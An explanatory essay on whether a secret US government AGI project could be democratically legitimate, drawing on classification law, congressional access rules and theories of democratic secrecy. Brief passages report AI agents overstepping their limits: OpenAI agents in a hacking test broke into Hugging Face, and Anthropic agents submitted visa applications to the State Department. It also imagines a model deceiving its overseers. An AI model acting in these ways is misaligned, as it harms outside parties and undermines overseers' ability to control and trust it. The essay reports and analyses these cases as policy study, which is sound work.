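# Secrecy and democratic legitimacy in a national AGI project

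## What would be secret, and what legitimacy means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Private companies lead the attempt to build it, but since 2024 several writers and a commission that advises Congress have proposed that the US government run or direct the work. Such a project would have to hide much of what it did from foreign states, and it could hardly do that without hiding the same things from Americans. A democratic government gets its right to decide for everyone from the people it governs, so it is fair to ask whether citizens can authorize a project they aren't allowed to look inside. The answer depends largely on what officials would hide and on what one thinks authorization requires.

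### AGI, model weights and the reasons to guard them

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how a single government-run program might limit its own risks, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, a stricter test than "nearly all". The phrase "Super Intelligence", now common in Washington, is looser. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and the administration still has to propose a federal definition, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Until it does, a government paper on Super Intelligence may concern any advanced AI.

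A current AI system consists mostly of its model weights, a very long list of numbers set through expensive training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the system without repeating that training, so a foreign state that stole an AGI's weights would have the AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. Training methods are worth guarding too, but they are harder to protect because engineers can remember them. Officials would also worry about criminals obtaining the system and about how rivals might react to news of progress. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of any such project to plan for sabotage and threats of military action as it nears its goal.

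All of this assumes that AGI is coming and that it would give great power to whoever had it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) disputes how far that forecast can be relied on. It argues that military and policy circles have cast AGI as a tool of global dominance despite open doubts about whether and when anyone can build it, and that this story has itself driven competition and justified heavy spending. Theft is still a problem for anyone who holds valuable model weights, but some of the argument for secrecy rests on a prediction made by people who may have an interest in it.

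### Four things a project could hide

A government could hide the project's existence, location and cost. It could hide the technical content, meaning the weights and the methods that produced them. It could hide what it learns about what the systems can do and how they might go wrong, for example from a test in which a model deceived its overseers or walked an amateur through making a biological weapon. It could also hide its decisions about use, such as which agencies may run the system, for which tasks, and how freely the system may act without human approval.

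Hiding one of these does not require hiding the others, as a recent and much smaller program shows. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs officials to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The program's existence is therefore public, as is the name of the office in charge. The technical content stays with the companies, which take part voluntarily and go on to release their models. The benchmark is secret, and officials share its results with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) told its clients that a developer has little means of challenging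 a designation, because the record is classified and there is no stated standard.

A government AGI project could also reverse that arrangement by keeping its weights secret and publishing its test results, much as AI companies publish scorecards for models whose weights they don't release. The separation is imperfect, because a detailed account of a model's weak points would help an attacker, and a series of published scores would show a rival how far ahead the project was. Political theorists draw a related distinction between shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist, and deep secrets, which they don't. Only the first of the four kinds of hiding makes the whole project a deep secret.

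### How classification works

Classification is the legal system by which the US government restricts information to people with clearance and a need to know. Congress has legislated on parts of it, but presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes. President Obama issued that order in December 2009, and its full text is in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). (Nuclear weapons information has a separate regime under the Atomic Energy Act, known as Restricted Data.)

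Under the executive order on classification, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or the information must come from work done by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. The official must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The second condition matters a lot for AI because it excludes weights that a company trains with its own money for its own customers. If the government took over the company, or paid it to produce the weights, an official could classify them.

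Information is Confidential if its disclosure would be expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". To read a classified file, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know, which Obama's order defines as a determination "within the executive branch" that the person requires the specific information for a lawful government task.

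Some classified information is further restricted to compartments. Intelligence sources and methods often fall under Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), for which an ordinary Top Secret clearance is insufficient. A few senior officials may also create special access programs if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules would not protect it. They must keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". An agency head may even admit only the director from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the whole classification system. Officials could plausibly put an AGI project, or at least its weights, in such a program.

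On paper, the rules do limit classification. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. They must mark which portions of a document are secret and, where practicable, put a small secret part in a separate annex so that the rest can circulate. They must also set an end date for the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for matters such as the design of weapons of mass destruction. Even ten years could outlast every decision about the project that voters might want to influence.

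Enforcement is the weak point because it stays inside the executive branch. People with authorized access may challenge a classification they think improper, and outsiders may ask an agency to review a document for release. Appeals in both cases go to a panel with members from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Advisor's staff. The president can change the panel's decisions, and the order gives no one a right to enforce it in court. Obama wrote in the preamble that democratic principles require the government to inform Americans of its activities, but that national defense has always required some secrecy. He left executive officials to balance the two case by case.

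### How members of Congress get access

Members of Congress need no security clearance because they are constitutional officers, as Daniel Schuman, a specialist on Congress, explains in PodRocket's *Can Congress Access Classified Information?* He thinks the members themselves should decide whether to see a given secret. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that congressional rules let the congressional office concerned judge need to know, while the executive branch claims that judgment for the agency where the information originated.

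The practical limits matter as much as this dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) reports that, as of May, each representative and senator could have two cleared personal aides, and senators on certain committees could have a third. Representatives' personal aides could not have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Executive agencies, most often the Defense Department, decide which aides receive clearance. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) observes that the executive branch therefore vets the people who help Congress oversee it. In about 2020, POGO found that most members had no aide cleared for Top Secret SCI. A senator with a classified report on an AI model's behavior might have no one with technical training whom they could lawfully ask for help reading it.

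Members of Congress who do not sit on the relevant committee get less access to classified information. In the House, the chair of the intelligence committee, after consulting the senior member of the minority party, decides whether another representative may attend a closed hearing or read the committee's files. The chair can refuse, offer a briefing, or grant partial or full access, and may restrict access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee has a more generous rule for members who ask. For the most sensitive covert actions, a president may notify only eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. Before seeing any classified information, every House member must swear not to disclose it without the House's authority. Senators take no such oath, but Senate rules require them to protect what the intelligence committee shares. A representative who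 learned something alarming about an AGI project could raise it with cleared colleagues, but would break the oath by telling voters without permission.

### Accepted and justified

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses in which people use the word "legitimate". In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if the people under it believe that it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it meets some standard that justifies its power, whatever people believe. Suppose a government built AGI in secret, announced it, and 70 percent of the public approved. The poll would show that the public accepted the project, but not whether officials had the right to go ahead before anyone knew. The political theorist David Beetham made a similar objection to Weber. He argued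 that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their simply believing in its legitimacy is not enough.

Democratic legitimacy is a government's right to make a decision for everyone because the people authorized it and can hold it to account. Most versions of the idea have three requirements. The first is authorization, which means that the people, or representatives they chose, approved the decision through a procedure with the power to approve it. This requirement comes from John Locke, who held that no one could come under another's political power without consent. The second is accountability, which means that those who decide must answer for the results, and that the public can remove or restrain them. This also draws on Locke, who applied consent to a regime's continuing performance as well as its founding. The third is that the government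 publicly state its reasons. John Rawls held that citizens may exercise power over one another only under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as reasonable people, could endorse, and that officials should justify decisions about those essentials in terms that others could accept.

Secrecy makes each of these harder in a different way. Authorization requires citizens to know something beforehand, but perhaps only a general description. Accountability can be delayed, but not indefinitely, and not until the decision is impossible to reverse. Reasons present a subtler problem because many followers of Rawls ask whether reasonable citizens *would* accept a justification. Officials could claim to pass that test without telling anyone the justification, and nobody outside could check the claim. Immanuel Kant, whose version of the social contract is also hypothetical, insisted that citizens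 must be free to write publicly about what they think is wrong in their ruler's arrangements, but that freedom is worth little if they don't know what the arrangements are.

Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified when people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow its directives than if they act on their own judgment. A defender of secrecy could argue that competent officials guarding a dangerous technology might meet this test without anyone's consent. But those officials would be hiding, among other things, whether they are competent and whether they are keeping the danger under control. John Simmons separates two questions that Raz's approach brings close together. He argues that showing it is better to have a state than to have none justifies having one, but that a particular state gains the right to command only from its citizens' actual consent.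 He was writing about whole states, so his argument applies only loosely to a single program, but the distinction is still useful. Proof that the United States would be safer with AGI than without it would show that the project was worth doing, but not who had the right to choose it.

David Hume pointed out that hardly any state has met the standard of actual consent, and few people would call every classified program illegitimate for failing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AGI may change society so profoundly that it requires democratic consent, which is a reason to ask more of it than of an ordinary weapon. According to the paper, a national project might be the most secure way to build AGI, but it would concentrate power and make decisions affecting all of humanity, most of whom cannot vote in American elections.

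### The decisions at stake

"Authorizing the project" is shorthand for several choices, and approval of one does not carry over to the rest.

- Whether to build AGI at all, and in what form. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalizing the companies, starting a separate government project and forming a public-private partnership.
- How fast to go. Hastings-Woodhouse would have leaders keep the option of abandoning the race if they find that they cannot build AGI safely. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run for a short time, and so could the president.
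- With what safeguards. Someone has to say how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable. Hastings-Woodhouse would give that power to a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress. The board would vote before training began, after its first and largest stage, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to further systems or data. Each step would need a supermajority.
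- For whose use. This covers the agencies, companies and allies that may run the system, and what the country does with a decisive advantage if it gets one. Executive Order 14409 contains a modest version of the choice, since officials and developers together select the "trusted partners" who receive early access to a powerful model.

Citizens could form a view on whether to build AGI knowing little more than that the project exists, what it is for and what it costs. To judge its uses, they would need to know at least the rules on who may run the system and for what. They would not need to see the weights or the training methods, which have the strongest case for secrecy, to make any of the four choices. Test results are a harder case because voters would need them to judge the pace and the safeguards, but a rival could use them to work out how far the project had got.

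## The dispute over a US government AGI project

The US government has not announced a project to build AGI. Supporters of such a project have said much more about protecting it from foreign spies than about getting citizens' consent. Some critics want a public project instead of a secret one, some want no government project at all, and some think the public should first decide whether anyone may build AGI.

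### Who has proposed one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and described this mainly as a forecast, whether people liked it or not. He expected the leading AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government rather than be formally nationalized. The Pentagon would deal with them much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

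Aschenbrenner also thinks this would be the best available option, partly for democratic reasons. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and he thinks superintelligence would at first be mainly a weapon. Democracies have decided that governments should control the military, so he thinks it would be reckless to leave such a weapon to a company's chief executive, who might be able to use it to overthrow the government. The Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American power, whereas AI companies' special governance structures, he writes, collapsed at their first test. He admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

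Aschenbrenner's chapter discusses secrecy from Americans mostly in a footnote. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he writes that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here". He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. In the main text he adds that Congress would probably have to be involved, because of the cost and for checks and balances. This would give citizens a form of consent through their representatives, but he doesn't say what members of Congress or voters would be told. One of his models for working with allies is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact between Churchill and Roosevelt to develop nuclear weapons jointly.

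The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea five months later. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the top recommendation of 32 in the commission's November 19, 2024 annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest minds at every task, a stricter standard than "nearly all" cognitive work. Because Congress would create the program, the public would know that it existed, unless Congress hid the money in a classified budget.

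Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility of a government AGI project around the start of March 2026, during a public dispute over military uses of AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had wanted guarantees that its AI would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, which Altman defended while taking questions on X. Futurism quotes him as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he thought this unlikely on the current path. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he believes an elected government should have more power than unelected companies. He also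 called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

Altman's argument relies on elections for public consent. An election gives officials the right to govern, but voters can't take a program into account if they don't know about it. Americans heard about the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons partly because Anthropic was a separate company that could refuse the Pentagon's terms. If a merger had put Anthropic's researchers inside a classified project, the same disagreement would probably have stayed secret.

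A president might not need a new law to start an AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defense, and lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and services. By reserving enough computing power for its own project, the government might be able to stop everyone else from training the most advanced models without formally taking over any company. A president who relied on the Act could claim Congress's approval, but Congress passed it in 1950 without considering AGI.

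### What exists in late 2026

Some existing programs have names that sound like AGI projects. The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, uses AI to speed up scientific research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects. AI developers have promised another $2.4 billion in computing power, according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a conservative opinion column in Townhall. The mission's purpose and budget are public.

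The Super Intelligence Force is a policy body. President Trump announced it on October 4, 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, consult companies and public interest groups, and answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Its name is misleading for anyone who uses "superintelligence" as Aschenbrenner does, since the government now applies the term to AI in general. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, and the office's programs continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

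The White House has released little about the Force, so most public information about its charter comes from press reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Its report is therefore due in early 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization. The president set up the Force himself and put an intelligence official in charge, so her complaint raises, on a smaller scale, the problem that a government AGI project would raise.

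The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that its members adopted the charter and asked the president's science advisers to study risks involving cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its main point of contact with Clayton's group. The law firm Bracewell writes in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that the task force's aims include coordinating prosecutions and stopping foreign states and criminals from misusing American AI. Neither body has announced any work on building AGI.

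Two bills proposed in Congress would evaluate or ban advanced AI, but neither would start a government AGI project. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 for a federal program to evaluate advanced systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that their bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process was running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Senate and House versions were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. The Center for American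 Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), wants the two chambers to set up a joint committee because of the danger from AI systems that do AI research.

### The argument for secrecy

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the risk that, on the current course, China could steal both the model weights and the methods behind them, and that dozens of rogue states could follow. He thinks a private company probably couldn't hold out against a determined Chinese intelligence service. Proper protection would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave and physical defense of the data centers. He considers security almost enough by itself to require a government project.

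Some recent evidence suggests that the threat is real. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go, but he did not say that a foreign state was behind it. The case also doesn't show that a government laboratory would be more secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing components could bring Chinese sabotage devices into its own data centers. Classifying the project would not fix compromised hardware. Companies manufacture and package most AI chips in Taiwan, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

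Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a few months could decide a war and also make development safer. If tests on a new model gave worrying results, the project's leaders could delay the next training run by, say, three months while they investigated. They could not risk the delay if a rival had stolen the same weights, so in this argument secrecy is also a safety measure. But leaders could just as well use the lead to go faster, and secrecy would prevent outsiders from finding out which they had done.

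News of progress could also alert rivals. A government that learned that the United States was close to AGI might speed up its own work, or sabotage or attack American data centers. This concern favors more secrecy than the other two, because it applies to test results and schedules and could even apply to the project's existence. But a project on Aschenbrenner's scale would be hard to hide. Companies would merge, hundreds of well-known researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. The commission has also publicly recommended the idea. Officials could more realistically hide how fast the project was moving, but voters would need to know that to judge the risks. Theorists of democratic secrecy treat these reasons for secrecy as one form of the argument from necessity.

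### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, has argued on the forum LessWrong that rivals would learn of a secret AGI project anyway, while citizens would not. Foreign governments can use spies to find out. The atomic bomb fits his claim, since Stalin had agents inside the Manhattan Project while most of Congress knew nothing about it. The argument is strong against hiding the project's existence and rough progress, which a single spy might report, but weaker against guarding the weights, which would be much harder to steal. A defender of secrecy might answer that a rival who has only a spy's account will be less sure of the facts than one who can read them in a newspaper. That is true, but an uncertain rival could just as easily assume the worst and race harder.

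In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose a national program without most of the secrecy. Matt Chessen works on the geopolitics of AGI at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They would model the program on Apollo. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which was a classified military effort with a single use in mind, Apollo was public and civilian, and it produced technology that the armed forces and private companies went on to use. They estimate that each project cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion at today's scale.

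Chessen and Martell argue that secret, centralized AGI development would concentrate power in a few hands, which democracy is supposed to prevent, and would make people suspicious of AI. They think people accept a technology when they understand its risks and believe the benefits outweigh them, and that distrust leads to heavy regulation and slow adoption. They cite American nuclear power, which they say caused only 11 deaths in 70 years but lost the public's trust because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. High costs and the accident at Three Mile Island also hurt the industry, so the example doesn't show how much damage secrecy did.

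They also think that if AGI is a general-purpose technology instead of a "wonder weapon", the race with China would favor the country that uses AGI most widely. Trying to keep the knowledge secret would then probably fail while slowing Americans down. They add that calling the program a Manhattan Project could provoke the militarized race that its supporters want to win. Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered* also questions whether building AGI is much like building a handful of atomic bombs, but treats the answer as far from obvious.

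Chessen and Martell still want to protect advanced models from theft, because they expect the models to become critical national assets. They agree with Aschenbrenner about guarding the weights but not about keeping the rest of the project secret. The Apollo comparison is weakest on the weights, because a rival could get the model by copying a file but could not have reached the Moon that way. Their case against secrecy is mostly about trust. Public trust in an open AGI program would make it legitimate in Weber's descriptive sense, but citizens would not have authorized it unless someone had asked them or their representatives. Chessen and Martell want people to take part in governing AI, but they don't say who would decide which parts of the program to keep secret.

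Another reply is to keep the secrecy but make it much narrower. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a response to Aschenbrenner, argues that an AI model is of limited use to a spy agency or an army until someone gives it the background information for a particular secret task. Governments already protect that information well, so they don't need to lock down the underlying models or enlist a whole industry. This is a reasonable description of how agencies might use today's chatbots, but it is less reassuring about AGI, because a thief could supply his own background information and use the stolen system for his own purposes.

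Adam Thierer rejects government control of AI, and full publicity and a vote in Congress would not change his view, because he thinks government shouldn't have this power at all. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI companies, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He was responding to proposals from both sides of American politics. Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring stakes. Thierer's main objection is that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, whereas competition lets people find out what works. He would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes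 and rules that apply to everyone. Aschenbrenner also says he believes in the private sector and normally opposes heavy government involvement, but he disagrees with Thierer because he puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons.

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all. They note that companies are openly working toward it and expect to succeed within two to five years. If the people whom AGI will affect don't shape that effort now, they may never have the chance. On this view, a congressional vote to fund a government project would settle who builds AGI but skip the most important decision, which is whether to allow it. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closer to what Lazar and Pascal are asking for, since it would require Congress to vote on whether to permit superintelligence. The usual response, that a democracy that gives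 up AGI leaves it to governments that don't consult their citizens, may be a good reason for voters to choose to build it, but it doesn't give officials the right to choose without them.

### What outsiders could debate after the Hugging Face break-in

A 2026 incident shows how much debate about AI risks depends on disclosure. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published findings. According to Townhall, more than a thousand OpenAI agents were involved.

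People outside the company could then argue about what to do. According to Townhall, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability. The heads of several rival companies backed him. At the White House, the companies then agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued instead that companies would be safer if they used most of their computing power to serve users rather than racing to have AI improve itself. The Townhall column favors a rule requiring companies to reserve at least 75 percent of that power for users.

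None of this required OpenAI to publish its weights, but it did depend on the company's willingness to report what had happened. Other incidents took longer to become public. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites an October report in *The New York Times* that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Clayton said that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. The reported charter refers only to notifying the government, which could receive such a notice without telling voters.

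If the agents had belonged to a classified government project, Hugging Face could still have announced the break-in, but it might never have learned who was responsible. METR's researchers would have needed clearances to investigate and permission to publish their findings. Officials would have had a serious reason to refuse, because foreign intelligence services could have learned from the reports how the agents carried out the attack.

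## When a democracy may keep secrets

If an official stopped outside researchers from publishing what they had found inside a secret AGI project, citizens would be unable to judge the project, even if the official were right about the danger. Political theorists have mostly approached this problem with spies, wars and police operations in mind. The most relevant ones agree that a democracy may keep some secrets, but they disagree about what gives it the right to do so and how much citizens must know for that right to exist.

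### Thompson's dilemma

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson starts from a conflict between two things voters want. They want to hold officials to account, which they can't do for actions they can't see. They also want some policies that would fail if officials announced them, such as a police operation that relies on undercover officers to break up a criminal gang. Citizens, he writes, "cannot evaluate some policies and processes because the act of evaluating defeats the policy". *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) stresses his point that the conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Because secrecy can also serve what voters want, a democrat can't settle the conflict by always choosing openness.

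Thompson considers two partial answers. Officials can keep a policy secret while it runs and disclose it later, or they can describe it in general terms and hide the details. For example, a city can debate whether its police should work undercover without naming any officers. But later disclosure may come too late for voters to change the decision, even if they can still punish the officials, and a general description may leave out what people would have objected to. Voters would learn almost nothing about an AGI project from the true statement that "the government is investing in AI for national defense."

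Someone also has to decide how long the delay lasts and how general the description is. If officials decide that alone and in private, citizens have no more control than before. Thompson's fuller answer is second-order publicity, which means public debate and decision about what officials may keep secret, who may do so and for how long, without revealing the secrets themselves. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) gives the published executive order on classification as an example. It is a rather weak example, because a president can rewrite the order without anyone else's approval. A statute that Congress had debated openly would come closer to Thompson's idea.

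*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* lists necessity and second-order publicity as separate arguments that Thompson makes for secrecy. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), however, he and Amy Gutmann require both, so the policy must need the secrecy and the public must be able to debate whether it does. Thompson admits that citizens may learn too little from such a debate for their approval to count as authorization. He also thinks that a few policies would fail even if officials discussed them only in general terms.

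### Shallow and deep secrets

People can debate a secret only if they know there is one. In *Legal Secrets* (1988), a study of contracts and other private dealings, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work but not what people said there, its content is a shallow secret, and she can ask about it or start looking for another job. If she has no idea that anyone met, it is a deep secret, and vigilance will not protect her. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust and that the law should normally forbid them. Some are harmless, such as a surprise birthday party.

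Gutmann and Thompson applied the distinction to governments. Citizens who know that officials are hiding a decision can demand to see it and can vote against those who refuse, but citizens who don't know are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers".

Pozen places state secrets on a scale from shallow to deep and measures their depth in four ways: how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. He thinks a simple division into deep and shallow doesn't fit a state, because its departments and citizens know different things. The same program can be a deep secret to Congress, a shallow one to the Justice Department and no secret at all inside the CIA.

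The number of people who know about the assassination plot matters because each of them might leak it or object to it. But a hundred CIA officers who share the same training may be less likely to object than three Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law that forbids assassination. What outsiders know also matters, including whether they have had fair notice that something of the kind might happen. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was waging war partly in secret, but that gave them no real notice that it was carrying out radiation experiments on human subjects. Timing matters too. Pozen would still call the assassination plot a deep secret if the public heard about it right after the prime minister died, because by then nobody could influence the decision.

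He accepts that there are good arguments for state secrets, but he thinks few of them extend to deep secrets. Officials may need privacy to speak frankly, but that only requires hiding what they said. Everyone knows that Supreme Court justices discuss cases behind closed doors, and they still seem to deliberate well enough. Likewise, people want the government to keep their personal data private and to publish the rules for using it.

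The drawbacks, on the other hand, increase with depth. Outsiders who don't know about a program can't object to it or offer knowledge that the people running it lack. An official who disagrees has hardly anyone to appeal to, which makes a leak more likely. Pozen thinks this may be why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, telephoned *The New York Times* about a surveillance program of the Bush administration. When a deep secret comes out, people feel more deceived than they would have with some warning. These are predictions from theory, as Pozen acknowledges, and they would be hard to test, because researchers can study only the deep secrets that someone has revealed and can't tell how those compare with the rest.

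Pozen also describes cases in which a deep secret seems to work. The CIA's plot would probably fail if anyone suspected it. Or suppose that federal health officials find a new virus and don't yet know how dangerous it is. They say nothing, to avoid a panic, and the virus turns out to be mild. Their silence looks wise, but they also decided that preventing a panic mattered more than letting people take their own precautions, and expertise about viruses doesn't settle that question. The political theorist Robert Dahl called rule by those supposedly best qualified "guardianship", and deep secrecy can introduce it without anyone voting for it. In an AGI project, officials might secretly decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the sake of speed.

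### Two AGI projects on Pozen's scale

Suppose Congress creates an AGI project by public statute, with a published budget, and officials classify only the model weights and training methods. Suppose instead that the president has the Pentagon pay a company to build AGI inside an "unacknowledged" special access program, whose existence is secret.

| | Public statute and budget, secret weights | Wholly hidden project |
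|---|---|---|
| How many people know it exists | Anyone who follows the news | Perhaps a few hundred officials and engineers |
| What sorts of people | Legislators, judges, journalists, competitors, foreign governments | People with clearances who work for the executive branch or its contractor |
| How much outsiders know | Purpose, cost, who is in charge and what kinds of information are secret | At most, that the Pentagon buys AI and has secret programs |
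| When they find out | Before Congress votes the money | After the system is in use, or when someone leaks |

The public project could still contain deep secrets. Congress might approve AGI for national defense without guessing that officials would use it to monitor Americans, or that they would classify a test in which the system deceived its overseers. Pozen calls this the problem of specification, because how deep a secret looks depends on how broadly one describes it. He notes that everybody expected secret weapons research during World War II, but hardly anyone could have expected a nuclear weapon. A statute would give citizens better notice if it named the permitted uses and required officials to announce serious test failures, even if they withheld the technical details.

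The president could make the project's secrecy shallower without releasing technical information by telling the intelligence committees, bringing in Justice Department lawyers and an inspector general, and finally announcing that the project exists. At each step, people with different duties would learn enough to object. The intelligence budget falls between deep and shallow secrecy. According to Pozen, everyone knows that it exists, many people know roughly what it includes, and members of Congress can read it.

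Hiding a project's existence would give the model weights some extra protection, since spies won't try to steal from a project they haven't heard of. That benefit shrinks if foreign intelligence services find out anyway, as Kokotajlo expects them to.

### Necessity and vindication

Defenders of a completely secret project would probably say that the country had no choice. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, finds two versions of this necessity argument. One is that the state must keep secrets to survive, and the other is that it must keep them to act effectively, because a government can't devalue its currency or infiltrate a gang if it announces the plan first. She traces both to the early modern doctrine of "reason of state", which held that rulers may break moral and legal rules to preserve the state. Early defenders of the doctrine didn't claim that it was democratic,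 but modern ones argue that survival is itself a democratic good, to be weighed against accountability. Gabriel Schoenfeld defended the secrecy of the Manhattan Project in this way, calling self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance".

There is a quite strong argument for secrecy in some circumstances. Citizens have a right to hold officials to account, and officials should not override it for small gains in efficiency. But the right lasts only as long as the democracy does. Suppose a hostile state was close to building AGI and would use it to dominate other countries, and an open American project would provoke an attack. A few years of concealment would then protect every later election, and voters might well choose it themselves if they could do so without the rival finding out. Philosophers call the underlying view threshold deontology, which holds that people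 must respect certain rights even when violating them would do more good, unless the consequences of respecting them are bad enough.

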